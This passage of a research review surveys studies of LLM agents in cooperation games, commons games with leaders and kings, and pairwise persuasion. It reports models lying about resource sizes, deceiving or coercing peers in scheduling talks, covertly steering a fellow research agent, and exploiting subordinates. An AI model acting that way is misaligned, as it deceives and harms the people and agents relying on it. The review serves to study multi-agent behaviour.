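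A conditional cooperator would contribute more with generous partners than with stingy ones, and only Claude Haiku clearly did. Qwen contributed more when nobody else contributed anything, and GPT-5.6 Luna let generous partners cover its share. The direction of influence depends partly on the game, because generous partners in the collective-risk game can fill the pool and make further contributions pointless, whereas in Li and Shirado's game another contribution is always worth the same to the group. A full pool therefore can't explain GPT-4o's decline in cooperation in groups with o1, so that decline is better evidence that the partners' behaviour changed its choices.

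The collective-risk results say little about reasoning itself. Qwen ran without a thinking mode, and the version of Grok was a non-reasoning one.

### Why the fishery gives the opposite result

How much DeepSeek-V3 cooperated depended heavily on the game. Five copies of it managed the lake almost perfectly, and four copies sustained it with GPT-4o-mini as the fifth fisher. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, however, DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 of 100 trials, and it cooperated in just 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, so it was not generally selfish. GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in January, contributed about as much as DeepSeek-V3 in the game with sanctions and never free-rode.

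This is probably because careful calculation favours restraint at the lake but free-riding in a public goods game. Curvo and colleagues suggest that groups may fail to sustain the lake because the agents can't predict the long-term consequences of their actions. A weak model takes 20 tons without working out that the fish will be gone. In the public goods game, a strong model works out that keeping 100 points leaves it 50 points better off whatever the others do.

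The two games have similar incentives at the margin. As long as no more than 50 tons remain after fishing, each ton left in the water becomes two tons next month. Split among five fishers, those two tons give 0.4 tons to the one who held back, the same return as a token in the Zurich game. If the others quietly make up the loss, a fisher at the lake also gains by overfishing.

The games differ in what happens if the other players don't react to a selfish move. Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in January and everyone takes 10 a month from then on. The lake collapses in the fourth month, and that fisher ends up with about 44 tons instead of 120. In the public goods game, every round starts with a fresh 100 points, so a player who keeps its points once loses nothing later unless the others react. A selfish player who looks ahead therefore has a much stronger reason to cooperate at the lake.

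The instructions also favor cooperation more in GovSim than in Li and Shirado's experiments. The fishers in GovSim have instructions to earn as much as they can over many months, and they can talk to each other, while Li and Shirado left the future uncertain and allowed no messages. A strong agent in GovSim could propose a catch limit and explain it. In a public goods game without messages, an agent that wants others to contribute can only keep contributing and hope they notice.

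Without its chat, GovSim is more like the public goods games, and *Theory of Scene* shows that the result then depends heavily on how the agents are prompted to reason. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B fished without talking, and only the reasoning instructions varied. With a standard prompt to reason before acting, the lake lasted 47% of the twelve months on average. It lasted 63% when each agent first predicted what the others would do, but 29% when each agent inferred the others' intentions and planned around them. It lasted 99% when the prompt had each agent work out whether the resource was contested and how the group should divide it.

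The paper attributes the failures to agents who expect others to harvest and so decide to harvest first. That explanation fits the worst result better than it fits the improvement from 47% to 63%. Whatever the explanation, the same model could ruin the lake or save it, so it is more informative to ask what a model reasons about than whether it reasons.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain why some stronger reasoners cooperate less, either. In the information-sharing task that Yadav and colleagues designed, an agent loses nothing by helping, yet o3 withheld information from the rest of its group. The researchers analysed 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts and attribute the failures in weak groups to deliberate choices, not misunderstanding. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game, where contributors give something up, but its groups reached 70.5% of perfect play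 when agents only had to answer requests, compared with 15% for o3. A model like R1 may cooperate when it loses nothing by doing so, while o3 seems to have treated a shared task as a competition.

### What newer models do

The link between reasoning and free-riding is weaker in newer models than in GPT-4o and o1, which both date from 2024. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate with and without extended thinking (39.3% and 39.8%). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version 26.5%. In Li and Shirado's data, the corresponding difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 98 percentage points in the public goods game.

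Across all 25 models, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted a model's cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Stronger models sometimes cooperated more, with Anthropic's larger models at around 70% and its small Haiku models at around 40%. But that comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the small ones also played against other models, including some that almost always defect. Playing against those models lowers the measured cooperation of any model that responds to its partners' behavior.

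Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected. These figures indicate which models a partner could influence.

| Model | Cooperates after the partner cooperated | Cooperates after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

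These rates suggest that if Claude Opus 4.6 played repeatedly with GPT-5 Nano, Opus would soon stop cooperating and GPT-5 Nano would never start. The weaker model would then change the stronger one, the reverse of what happened with GPT-4o and o1. The dataset doesn't include this pair because the largest models did not play against other models.

Cooperation can also drop when a game is about to end. In these ten-round games, the agents knew which round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. A partner that had learned to rely on Gemini's cooperation would lose in the final round.

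de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older and newer models more directly. Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. The model also learned whether the partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation, and saw its facial expression after each round. The older models, including GPT-4o, responded to all three signals. The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, relied mainly on reputation and on what the partner actually did.

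In a control game with no conflict between selfish and group interests, cooperating always gave the highest payoff. The newer models cooperated almost every time, whereas the older ones had not reliably done so. This supports the suspicion that the older models' cooperation was only loosely connected to the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain all of the change. But if the pattern holds in groups, a newer reasoning model should contribute more than o1 did when its partners are generous, and stop sooner when they free-ride.

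## Leaders, bosses and the power of a role

In the language-model games described so far, all agents in a group had the same powers. Real systems are often less equal, for example when the most capable model directs cheaper ones. If the cheaper models then behave differently, the cause may be the leading model's ability or its role, meaning what its position allows it to see and do, and when it acts. Two studies from 2026, and the fishing experiments in a third, hold ability constant by running each group on a single model, and change the agents' roles or the relations between them that the prompt describes.

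### An elected leader at the lake

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elected leaders to GovSim. Eight agents share the 100-ton lake for up to six months, and the remaining fish multiply each month by a random factor between 1 and 3. At the start of a month, the candidates for leader publish agendas, usually with a catch quota, and the other agents elect the one with the most votes. All eight then see the winning agenda and privately choose their catches. The leader sees the true catches, writes a report on them and opens the discussion. The leader can't enforce a quota, but its agenda, unlike the chat in the original game, reaches everyone before the first harvest.

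The prompt gives each candidate one of four characters. An altruistic candidate puts the others first, a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, an individualistic one cares only about its own income, and a competitive one also wants to beat the others. Elected groups have four candidates and four ordinary voters, and all of them fish. Other groups have one permanent leader or none. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt asked for honesty, averaged over ten runs of each setting.

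| Group | Total catch (tons) | Months survived (of 6) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leader (three mixes of candidates) | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that, across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Averaging the results in their detailed tables gives smaller gains, of about 43% and 58%. They also report that groups with elected leaders caught 16.7% more than groups with permanent leaders. But a quarter of the permanent leaders were competitive, and the groups they led usually emptied the lake in the first month. Groups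 with a permanent prosocial leader caught more than groups with elected leaders in seven of the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction. Elections therefore seem to help mainly by keeping competitive leaders out.

The GPT-4o figures also give a rough estimate of a leader's influence. Leaderless groups caught about 62 tons a month, or 7.8 per agent. With a permanent prosocial leader, the group caught about 38 tons, of which the leader took 4.9 and the other seven agents about 4.7 each. Only about 3 tons of the 24-ton difference came from the leader's own restraint, and the rest came from the other agents catching less. The estimate ignores differences in the fish stock, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the leader changed what the others did.

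The same calculation is less informative for elected groups, because half of their members have special characters that affect how much they fish whether or not they win the election. A comparison with leaderless groups therefore mixes the effect of leadership with the effect of having altruists in the group.

It is also unclear how much of the influence comes from the leader's role rather than the content of the agenda. In one group with a prosocial leader, the agents' memories repeatedly mention an agreed limit of 5 tons each, and a single line containing a number was enough to rescue many models in the original fishery. A useful control would show the agents the same agenda without attributing it to a leader.

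Leadership sometimes helped groups fish more rather than less. Leaderless groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash survived for 5.9 out of 6 months, but they fished so cautiously that they caught only 114 tons. Groups with elected leaders survived about as long and caught 213 tons.

### Votes, attention and honesty

In groups with one candidate of each character, the altruistic and prosocial candidates together received 3 to 4 of the 4 votes, while the competitive candidate often got none. The exception was Gemini voters, who sometimes favoured the individualist, particularly when the prompt allowed deception.

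The voters had an easy choice because the selfish candidates were open about their intentions. Even when the prompt allowed deception, one individualist's published agenda listed maximising its personal gain as a principle and included a plan to bend the rules without getting caught. The elections show that these models reject a candidate that announces it will exploit them, but provide only weak evidence that the models would recognise one that hid its intentions.

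Faulkner and colleagues measured influence in the discussions by giving an agent a point whenever another agent mentioned it by name or picked it to speak next. Prosocial candidates averaged 82.6 points and competitive ones 63.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another measure gave more weight to attention from agents that received a lot of attention themselves. On that measure, individualists scored higher than prosocial candidates in groups with more selfish candidates, although the individualists usually lost the elections. Faulkner and colleagues call them "influential outsiders".

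These scores measure attention better than influence, because a mention counts the same whether it is praise or blame. In one conversation, a prosocial leader names two agents for catching too much fish and asks them to explain, which raises both agents' scores.

Another conversation is better evidence that an agent without the leader's role can influence the group. Julia, an altruistic leader, leads the discussion and proposes a quota of 4.1 tons. Jack, an individualist who caught 20 tons the month before, asks for 6, and four other agents support him. Julia raises her proposal to 5 tons and then to 5.5, about three-quarters of the way from 4.1 to Jack's figure.

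Faulkner and colleagues present inequality as a drawback of elected leadership, comparing an equality score of 0.79 in elected groups with 0.97 under a permanent prosocial leader. But with GPT-4o, leaderless groups were no more equal than elected ones. The inequality seems to come largely from the candidates' characters. In groups with one candidate of each kind, the competitive one took 11.5 tons a month, while the altruistic and prosocial ones took about 4.7. Equality was 0.91 in groups without a competitive candidate.

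In half of the runs, the prompt allowed agents to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information. With eight GPT-4.1 agents, this reduced the survival time of groups with elected leaders from 5.4 months to 3.3, slightly less than the 3.4 months of leaderless groups under the same prompt. Survival time with elected leaders fell only from 4.5 months to 4.1 for GPT-4o and did not fall for Gemini. All the agents had this permission, so the drop can't be attributed to leaders' reports alone. The paper doesn't count false reports, but it includes one in which a competitive leader claimed that 56 tons were left after the group had tried to take 144 tons from a 100-ton lake. The leader had doubled the stock before subtracting the catch, which could be a lie or a mistake.

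### A boss and a king

A leader in those groups could only propose and report. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested roles with direct power over the resource, using a design that Cox, Ostrom and Walker developed for people. Four agents, who cannot talk to each other, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. What remains after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total left in the pool. An agent that takes an extra $12 therefore gains $1 in that round, while each of the others loses $3. When the pool is full, the agents can take $15 each and it will refill completely.

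| Game | What the dominant agent sees before taking | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | There is no dominant agent | Everyone takes up to $30 at the same time |
| Boss | What the three workers took and what is left | Take up to $30, after the workers |
| King | What the three peasants took and what is left | Take any amount up to everything left |
| King with announcements | The same, plus the true pool before the peasants choose | Announce a true or false pool size to the peasants, then take any amount left |

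Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The king's share is the average percentage the king took of what the peasants had left.

| Model | Equals (rounds) | Boss (rounds) | King (rounds) | King with announcements (rounds) | King's share | King's share with announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 30% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 15% | 52% |
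| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 26% | 30% |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 42% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 38% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 48% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 96% | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
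| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The pool survived all twelve rounds in 52 of the 55 games between equals, 36 of those with a boss, 15 of those with a king and 7 of those with a king that made announcements. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to have caused these differences. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o groups still survived every game and GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed almost immediately.

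A model's behaviour among equals did not reliably predict its behaviour as king. Groups of GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the GovSim lake in January, sustained this pool in every game between equals. As king, the same model took nearly everything. It could do the necessary arithmetic, since it answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount. In one game, its stated reasoning compared payoffs only for the current round, and it took $72 of the remaining $78. General ability didn't guarantee restraint either, as GPT-5's groups collapsed after 3.8 rounds while those of the older GPT-4o survived.

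The king causes much of this damage directly. A king that takes 96% of what is left ruins the pool whatever the others do, so the strong correlation Borah finds between the dominant agent's share and the pool's survival (r = −0.86) is weak evidence that the king influences the others. The subordinates' choices are more informative.

### How subordinates respond

Peasants choose before the king has done anything, so their first choices show how they respond to the role itself. The next table gives average first-round amounts. The paper reports how much the peasants "leave", which is used in the table to mean $30 minus what each peasant took. The figures match that reading, but they are too low to be the remaining pool, which can't fall below $30 when three peasants take at most $30 each.

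| Model | Each peasant takes | The king takes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $17.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $72.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $25.80 |
| o3 | $19.80 | $12.60 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $28.80 |

The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, reacted most strongly to the king's power, changing their behaviour before any king used it. Their peasants often argued that the king would take whatever they left, so they should take as much as possible first. The o3 peasants misjudged their kings, who took less in the first round than any other model's kings. Over the whole game, o3 peasants exceeded an equal sustainable share in 68% of their choices, compared with 9% when all players were equals.

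A boss that takes the maximum every round can instead lead its workers to take less. GPT-5's boss took about $30 a round, and its workers took about $9 each instead of $15, which kept the group's total just below the sustainable $60. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 each in a group of equals. The workers' restraint preserved the pool and let the boss take a larger share. They could calculate how much to leave because the boss's take was capped at $30. Across the six models in the main analysis, groups survived for 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

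### A king that controls the information

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama did so every time, o3 in 39 of 43 rounds and o4-mini in 3 of 6. Most understated the pool, but GPT-4o-mini overstated it. Understating the pool encourages peasants to take less, which leaves more for the king. The prompt told the king that the announcement did not need to be true and asked it to explain its strategy, so the result doesn't show how often models would lie unprompted.

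The effect varied by model. GPT-4o and Gemini had been the most reliable kings, but both took a larger share once they could make announcements, and their groups no longer always survived. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed. o3 kings took a smaller share and their groups lasted slightly longer, although five games are too few to show a real improvement. In one game, an o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120 and then took nothing, so a false report can protect a resource as well as help a king exploit it.

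Across the six main models, Borah found no reliable further drop in survival compared with the ordinary king game, but payoffs became less equal and the king's average share rose from 56% to 65%. A separate test measured whether models could detect false announcements when they had enough information to calculate the true pool. GPT-4o-mini was right 6% of the time and Llama 4%, while o4-mini judged every announcement correctly. A lying king could probably mislead weak peasants more easily than strong ones, but these games didn't test that because every group ran on a single model.

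### Changing only the stated relations

Giving an agent a role also suggests how others should treat it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests the effect of that suggestion without giving any agent more power or information than the others. Its GovSim prompts describe how each pair of agents relates, with a score of 1 or −1 for attitude, trust or openness to the other's proposals. All agents see all the scores.

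The statements alone could determine whether a fishery survived. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents scored 81 to 82 points higher when all relations were positive than when all were negative, on a combined score with a maximum of 100 that depended mostly on survival and overfishing. Across four models and three types of relation, 10 of the 12 differences were clearly positive, and the two unclear ones both involved Qwen-3-32B. The prompt also told agents to consider these relations in all their decisions, so part of the effect is agents following that instruction.

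Describing the relations between agents as positive did not reliably raise scores compared with not describing them at all. Groups of five GPT-4.1 agents scored about the same either way. Describing every relation as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with three agents, so a neutral description can't be assumed to work as a control that has no effect.

In debates, which did mix models, encouraging agents to follow each other's recommendations could increase agreement but reduce accuracy. One team of three open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions. When the models initially disagreed, they reached unanimity 34% of the time under negative influence scores and 77% under positive ones. But the share of these disagreements that ended in a unanimous wrong answer also rose, from 11% to 32%. If a developer tells weaker models to listen to a strong one, that instruction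 may change their answers even if the strong model's arguments add nothing.

All the relations in this study were mutual. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* leaves one-way authority to future work.

### Crossing role with ability

Some teamwork studies now vary both role and ability, though not in a shared-resource game. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents in simulated physical environments, weak workers with a strong leader covered nearly as much of a task as an all-strong team, but their rate of complete success was only slightly above the midpoint between all-weak and all-strong teams. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that each of six mixed teams coordinated worse than its member models did on average in single-model teams, and that reassigning roles among the same models changed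 the results. *TeamBench* (2026) has the most complete design, testing three models in all 27 possible assignments to the roles of planner, executor and verifier.

A model recognised as the expert may have little influence if it has no special role. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the expert was identified, because they compromised instead of deferring to it.

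The missing experiment would keep the same strong and weak models in a group and change only which one has the power. Borah's first-round figures suggest how much this could matter. In a group of one GPT-4o agent and three GPT-4o-mini agents, with GPT-4o as king, the three peasants would take about $44, leaving $76. If the king then took its usual $17, the remaining $58 would grow back to $116. With a GPT-4o-mini agent as king instead, the peasants would take about $42, leaving $78. If the king then took 96% of that, only $3 would remain and the pool would collapse in the first round.

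This projection is reasonable for the peasants' first choices, which they make without seeing anyone else's, but less certain for the kings and for later rounds. A full test would also run the same four agents without a king, to measure the effect of the role. It would need versions with and without messages, because without them a strong king cannot explain a sustainable limit to its peasants, and strong peasants cannot persuade a weak king not to empty the pool.

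## Persuasion, deception and bargaining between pairs of agents

Even when neither of two agents has power over the other, one can change what the other does by arguing, lying, threatening or bargaining hard. Experiments with pairs make it easier to see whether ability helps an agent do this, because neither agent can follow a group or defer to a leader. They can also separate the ability to influence others from the ability to resist influence. A strong model might sway a weak one because it argues well, or because the weak one would give in to almost any agent.

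### Two assistants and one meeting

Smith and colleagues told one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another, and in two of their settings the agents are peers. In one, two assistants look for a meeting time for the people they represent. Each assistant sees only its own person's calendar, which has one preferred slot, some acceptable ones and some undesirable ones that clash with other appointments. Each person's preferred slot is undesirable for the other, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. In one example, one person wants 11:00, the other wants 13:00, and 9:00 would suit them both.

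Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each tested as the influencing agent. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two lighter models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. Each row of the table covers at least about 2,000 runs.

| Instruction to the influencing agent | Won its preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
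|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

With fair negotiation, nearly every pair settled on the compromise. With persuasion, the influencing agent got its preferred slot far more often, but runs also ended without a meeting about as often, so it gained nothing on average. In every run that ended without a meeting, the influencing agent kept to its preferred slot until the end. The coercion figures are not fully comparable with the others, because a mistake in the set-up stopped those runs after 8 messages instead of 12.

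The persuasion instruction told the agent both to argue and to hold its slot, so the results don't separate the two effects. The coercion instruction forbade concessions and arguments about the merits, yet coercion won the preferred slot more often than persuasion did. Much of the gain from persuasion may therefore come from refusing to give up the slot, although the coercion runs also involved threats. A control in which the agent holds its slot without arguing or threatening would help settle this. The comparison between persuasion and deception is cleaner, because both instructions told the agent to hold its slot and only the deception instruction allowed it to lie. Permission to lie raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, probably because the target could not check claims about a calendar it could not see.

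These gains left the other side worse off. If the person the target agent represents were scored on the same scale, their average would be about 0.49 with fair negotiation, at most 0.14 with persuasion and less than 0.09 with deception. The two people's combined score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.65 with persuasion, a loss of about a third, and to about 0.87 with deception, which mostly moved the benefit from one person to the other.

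The result also depended on the target.

| Target | Persuasion: preferred slot | Persuasion: no meeting | Deception: preferred slot | Deception: no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 62% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 23% | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 19% | 84% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave way to persuasion. It offered the compromise slot in 94% of these runs, but the influencing agent usually refused. The two lighter models gave way about half the time. This may be because weaker models are easier to persuade, but with only three targets from three developers, the difference could also come from how each company trains its models. Deception worked better than persuasion on Sonnet, winning the influencing agent its preferred slot in more than half of the runs.

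### Two researchers on one forum

The other peer setting has no conflict of interest that the target knows about. Two agents simultaneously research how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. They share files, a leaderboard and a forum, but can't message each other directly. In baseline runs, both pursue their research in good faith. In persuasion runs, one has hidden instructions to draw the other towards a different idea without making anything up. A language model then reads the target's work and scores, from 0 to 1, how far the target has moved towards that idea. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a change of direction.

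Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by 21 percentage points on average. The effect was clearly positive in 12 of 23 pairs of models and clearly negative in none. Fabrication was rare, so this is fairly good evidence that the persuasion was honest, apart from the hidden aim. Every model also raised approval rates in the three approval tasks, with no clear ranking of persuaders, but 57% of the persuasion runs in those tasks contained a false claim.

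The research setting produced a rough ranking that did not follow size or general ability. Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the lightweight Grok 4.1 Fast had large effects on at least two of the three targets. Grok 4.20 came next. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little or no effect. These results include every run, however hard the agent tried, so a small effect may reflect reluctance as much as inability.

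Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also easy to redirect in this setting. When a second copy of Sonnet tried to redirect it, the rate at which it changed direction rose by more than 62 points. The same model had refused nearly every attempt to talk it into a bad meeting time, probably because the scheduling assistant had someone else's interests to defend, whereas a researcher is supposed to respond to a colleague's findings. An agent that ignored the forum would resist redirection but would also be a worse collaborator.

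Repeated interaction also seems to make persuasion more effective. In a pilot with Sonnet as the persuader and GPT-5.4 mini as the target, the target changed direction in 20% of 15 runs when the two agents had 8 work sessions between them, and in 64% of 207 runs when they had 16. Tests that stop after one or two messages could miss most of this kind of influence.

### Persuasiveness and susceptibility

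Bozdag and colleagues' 2025 framework, *Persuade Me if You Can*, measures how persuasive a model is separately from how easily it is persuaded. Smith and colleagues credit it with showing that agents can shift each other's positions over several turns. They add that its agents had roles that told them to persuade, so the results reflect instruction-following more than strategic ability. The same caution applies to Smith and colleagues' own experiments.

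Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested how strength affects both persuaders and targets by having seven models try to persuade each other in every combination. Three of the models were tested with reasoning on and off, which gave ten versions. The target first answered a multiple-choice knowledge question correctly, then read a message arguing for a particular wrong answer. The study ranked the versions' strength by their scores on a mathematics test. Weaker targets adopted the wrong answer more often, but weaker persuaders were about as successful as stronger ones.

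Turning on reasoning in targets lowered the rate at which they adopted the wrong answer by 3.4 percentage points on average, or by 10.4 points when persuaders also showed their own reasoning text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases both persuasive power and resistance, but the evidence on persuasive power is weaker. Persuaders gained an average of 21 points when the target could read their reasoning text. When they reasoned but did not show the text, the effect was −8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

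To find out what made the visible text persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other material.

| What the target saw along with the argument | Adopted the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
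| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless filler produced most of the gain in persuasiveness, and repeating the conclusion worked better than adding real reasoning. Content still mattered, because adding another model's reasoning, which could contradict the argument, made the message less persuasive than adding nothing. But a strong model that writes at length could have more influence than a concise one without arguing any better. A fair comparison of persuaders should therefore use messages of equal length.

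*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models differ much more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. In morally ambiguous scenarios, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their original decision almost half the time, while other models mostly kept theirs. Persuasion largely failed when the right choice was clear. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that models were easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on questions of fact.

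### When a better sender gains more

Stronger persuaders show the clearest advantage in an experiment based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose an agent wants a colleague to adopt its plan. The colleague thinks the plan has a 30% chance of working and will adopt it only if that chance is at least 50%. The colleague never adopts the plan if the agent reveals nothing, but adopts it 30% of the time if the agent runs a perfect test and reports the result.

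The agent can do better with a less accurate test. If the test passes every good plan and three-sevenths of the bad ones, the chance of a pass is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of all passes then come from good plans, so a pass raises the colleague's estimate that the plan is good to exactly 50%. The colleague adopts the plan 60% of the time. The agent has not lied, and the colleague knows how the test works. A model that is good at choosing what to reveal could therefore gain influence over another without deceiving it.

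*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used a looser version of this set-up. The receiver rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the sender tried to raise the rating with one message or over three rounds. The next table shows each sender's average gain in points with the same receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, on 475 claims.

| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
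| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness improves with size. The best senders are large, and their advantage grows when they can respond to the receiver. But Llama-3.3-70B, which is nearly nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B, gained only 0.02 points more with either number of rounds. Training and reasoning probably explain more of the ranking than size does.

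Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to make a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, more persuasive. Their other tables show how much the sender's advantage depends on the receiver. The next table combines Llama-3.2-3B's average gains before and after one of two kinds of training with those of DeepSeek-R1.

| Receiver | Rounds | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
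| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

With a single message, the trained small model did as well as DeepSeek-R1 against Qwen2.5-7B and nearly as well against Mistral-7B. Even the untrained small model shifted Mistral's rating by 1.21 points, so Mistral may respond to almost any message, or may raise its rating whenever it is asked again. The large gap between strong and weak senders appears mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, the receiver that Cheng and You used to rank the senders. All three receivers are about the same size, so size is also a poor guide to how easily a model can be persuaded.

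*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were generally more persuasive in social media text, but that targeted training made smaller ones considerably more persuasive.

*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025), however, found that the larger versions of four models had no advantage in wins over the smaller ones (p = 0.991) in a game inspired by *Among Us*. One impostor tried to eliminate four crewmates, who could discuss their suspicions and vote a player out. The study used a smaller and a larger version each of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In most of the 640 games, the impostor and the crewmates ran on different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller version, won the most games, 100 out of 150, and GPT-4o won the fewest, 60.

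These wins are a poor measure of persuasion, because a model can lose for reasons unrelated to its arguments. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 games, and 23 of those impostors ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one game, an impostor began its alibi by stating that it was the impostor. As an impostor, GPT-4o spent 76% of its rounds pretending to do tasks, so its games often reached the time limit, which counts as a win for the crewmates. Players that wrote more won slightly less often, whereas longer messages were usually more persuasive in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A longer statement also gives listeners more to check when they have seen some of the events themselves.

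The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A persuader's skill makes little difference when the target already knows the answer, and more when the subject is a matter of opinion and the conversation continues. If the target can't check the facts, a willingness to lie may matter more than skill. Each study also defines "stronger" differently, for example as scoring higher in mathematics or being a larger version of the same model.

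The results are more consistent about targets. Most weak models in these experiments were easily persuaded, often by weak persuaders as well as strong ones. If a weak agent follows a strong one, its susceptibility may explain this better than the strong agent's skill. The main exception is a longer exchange with a target that resists the first message. Llama-3.1-8B was such a target, and the best persuaders gained several times as much as the worst in longer exchanges with it.

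### A marketplace with unequal agents

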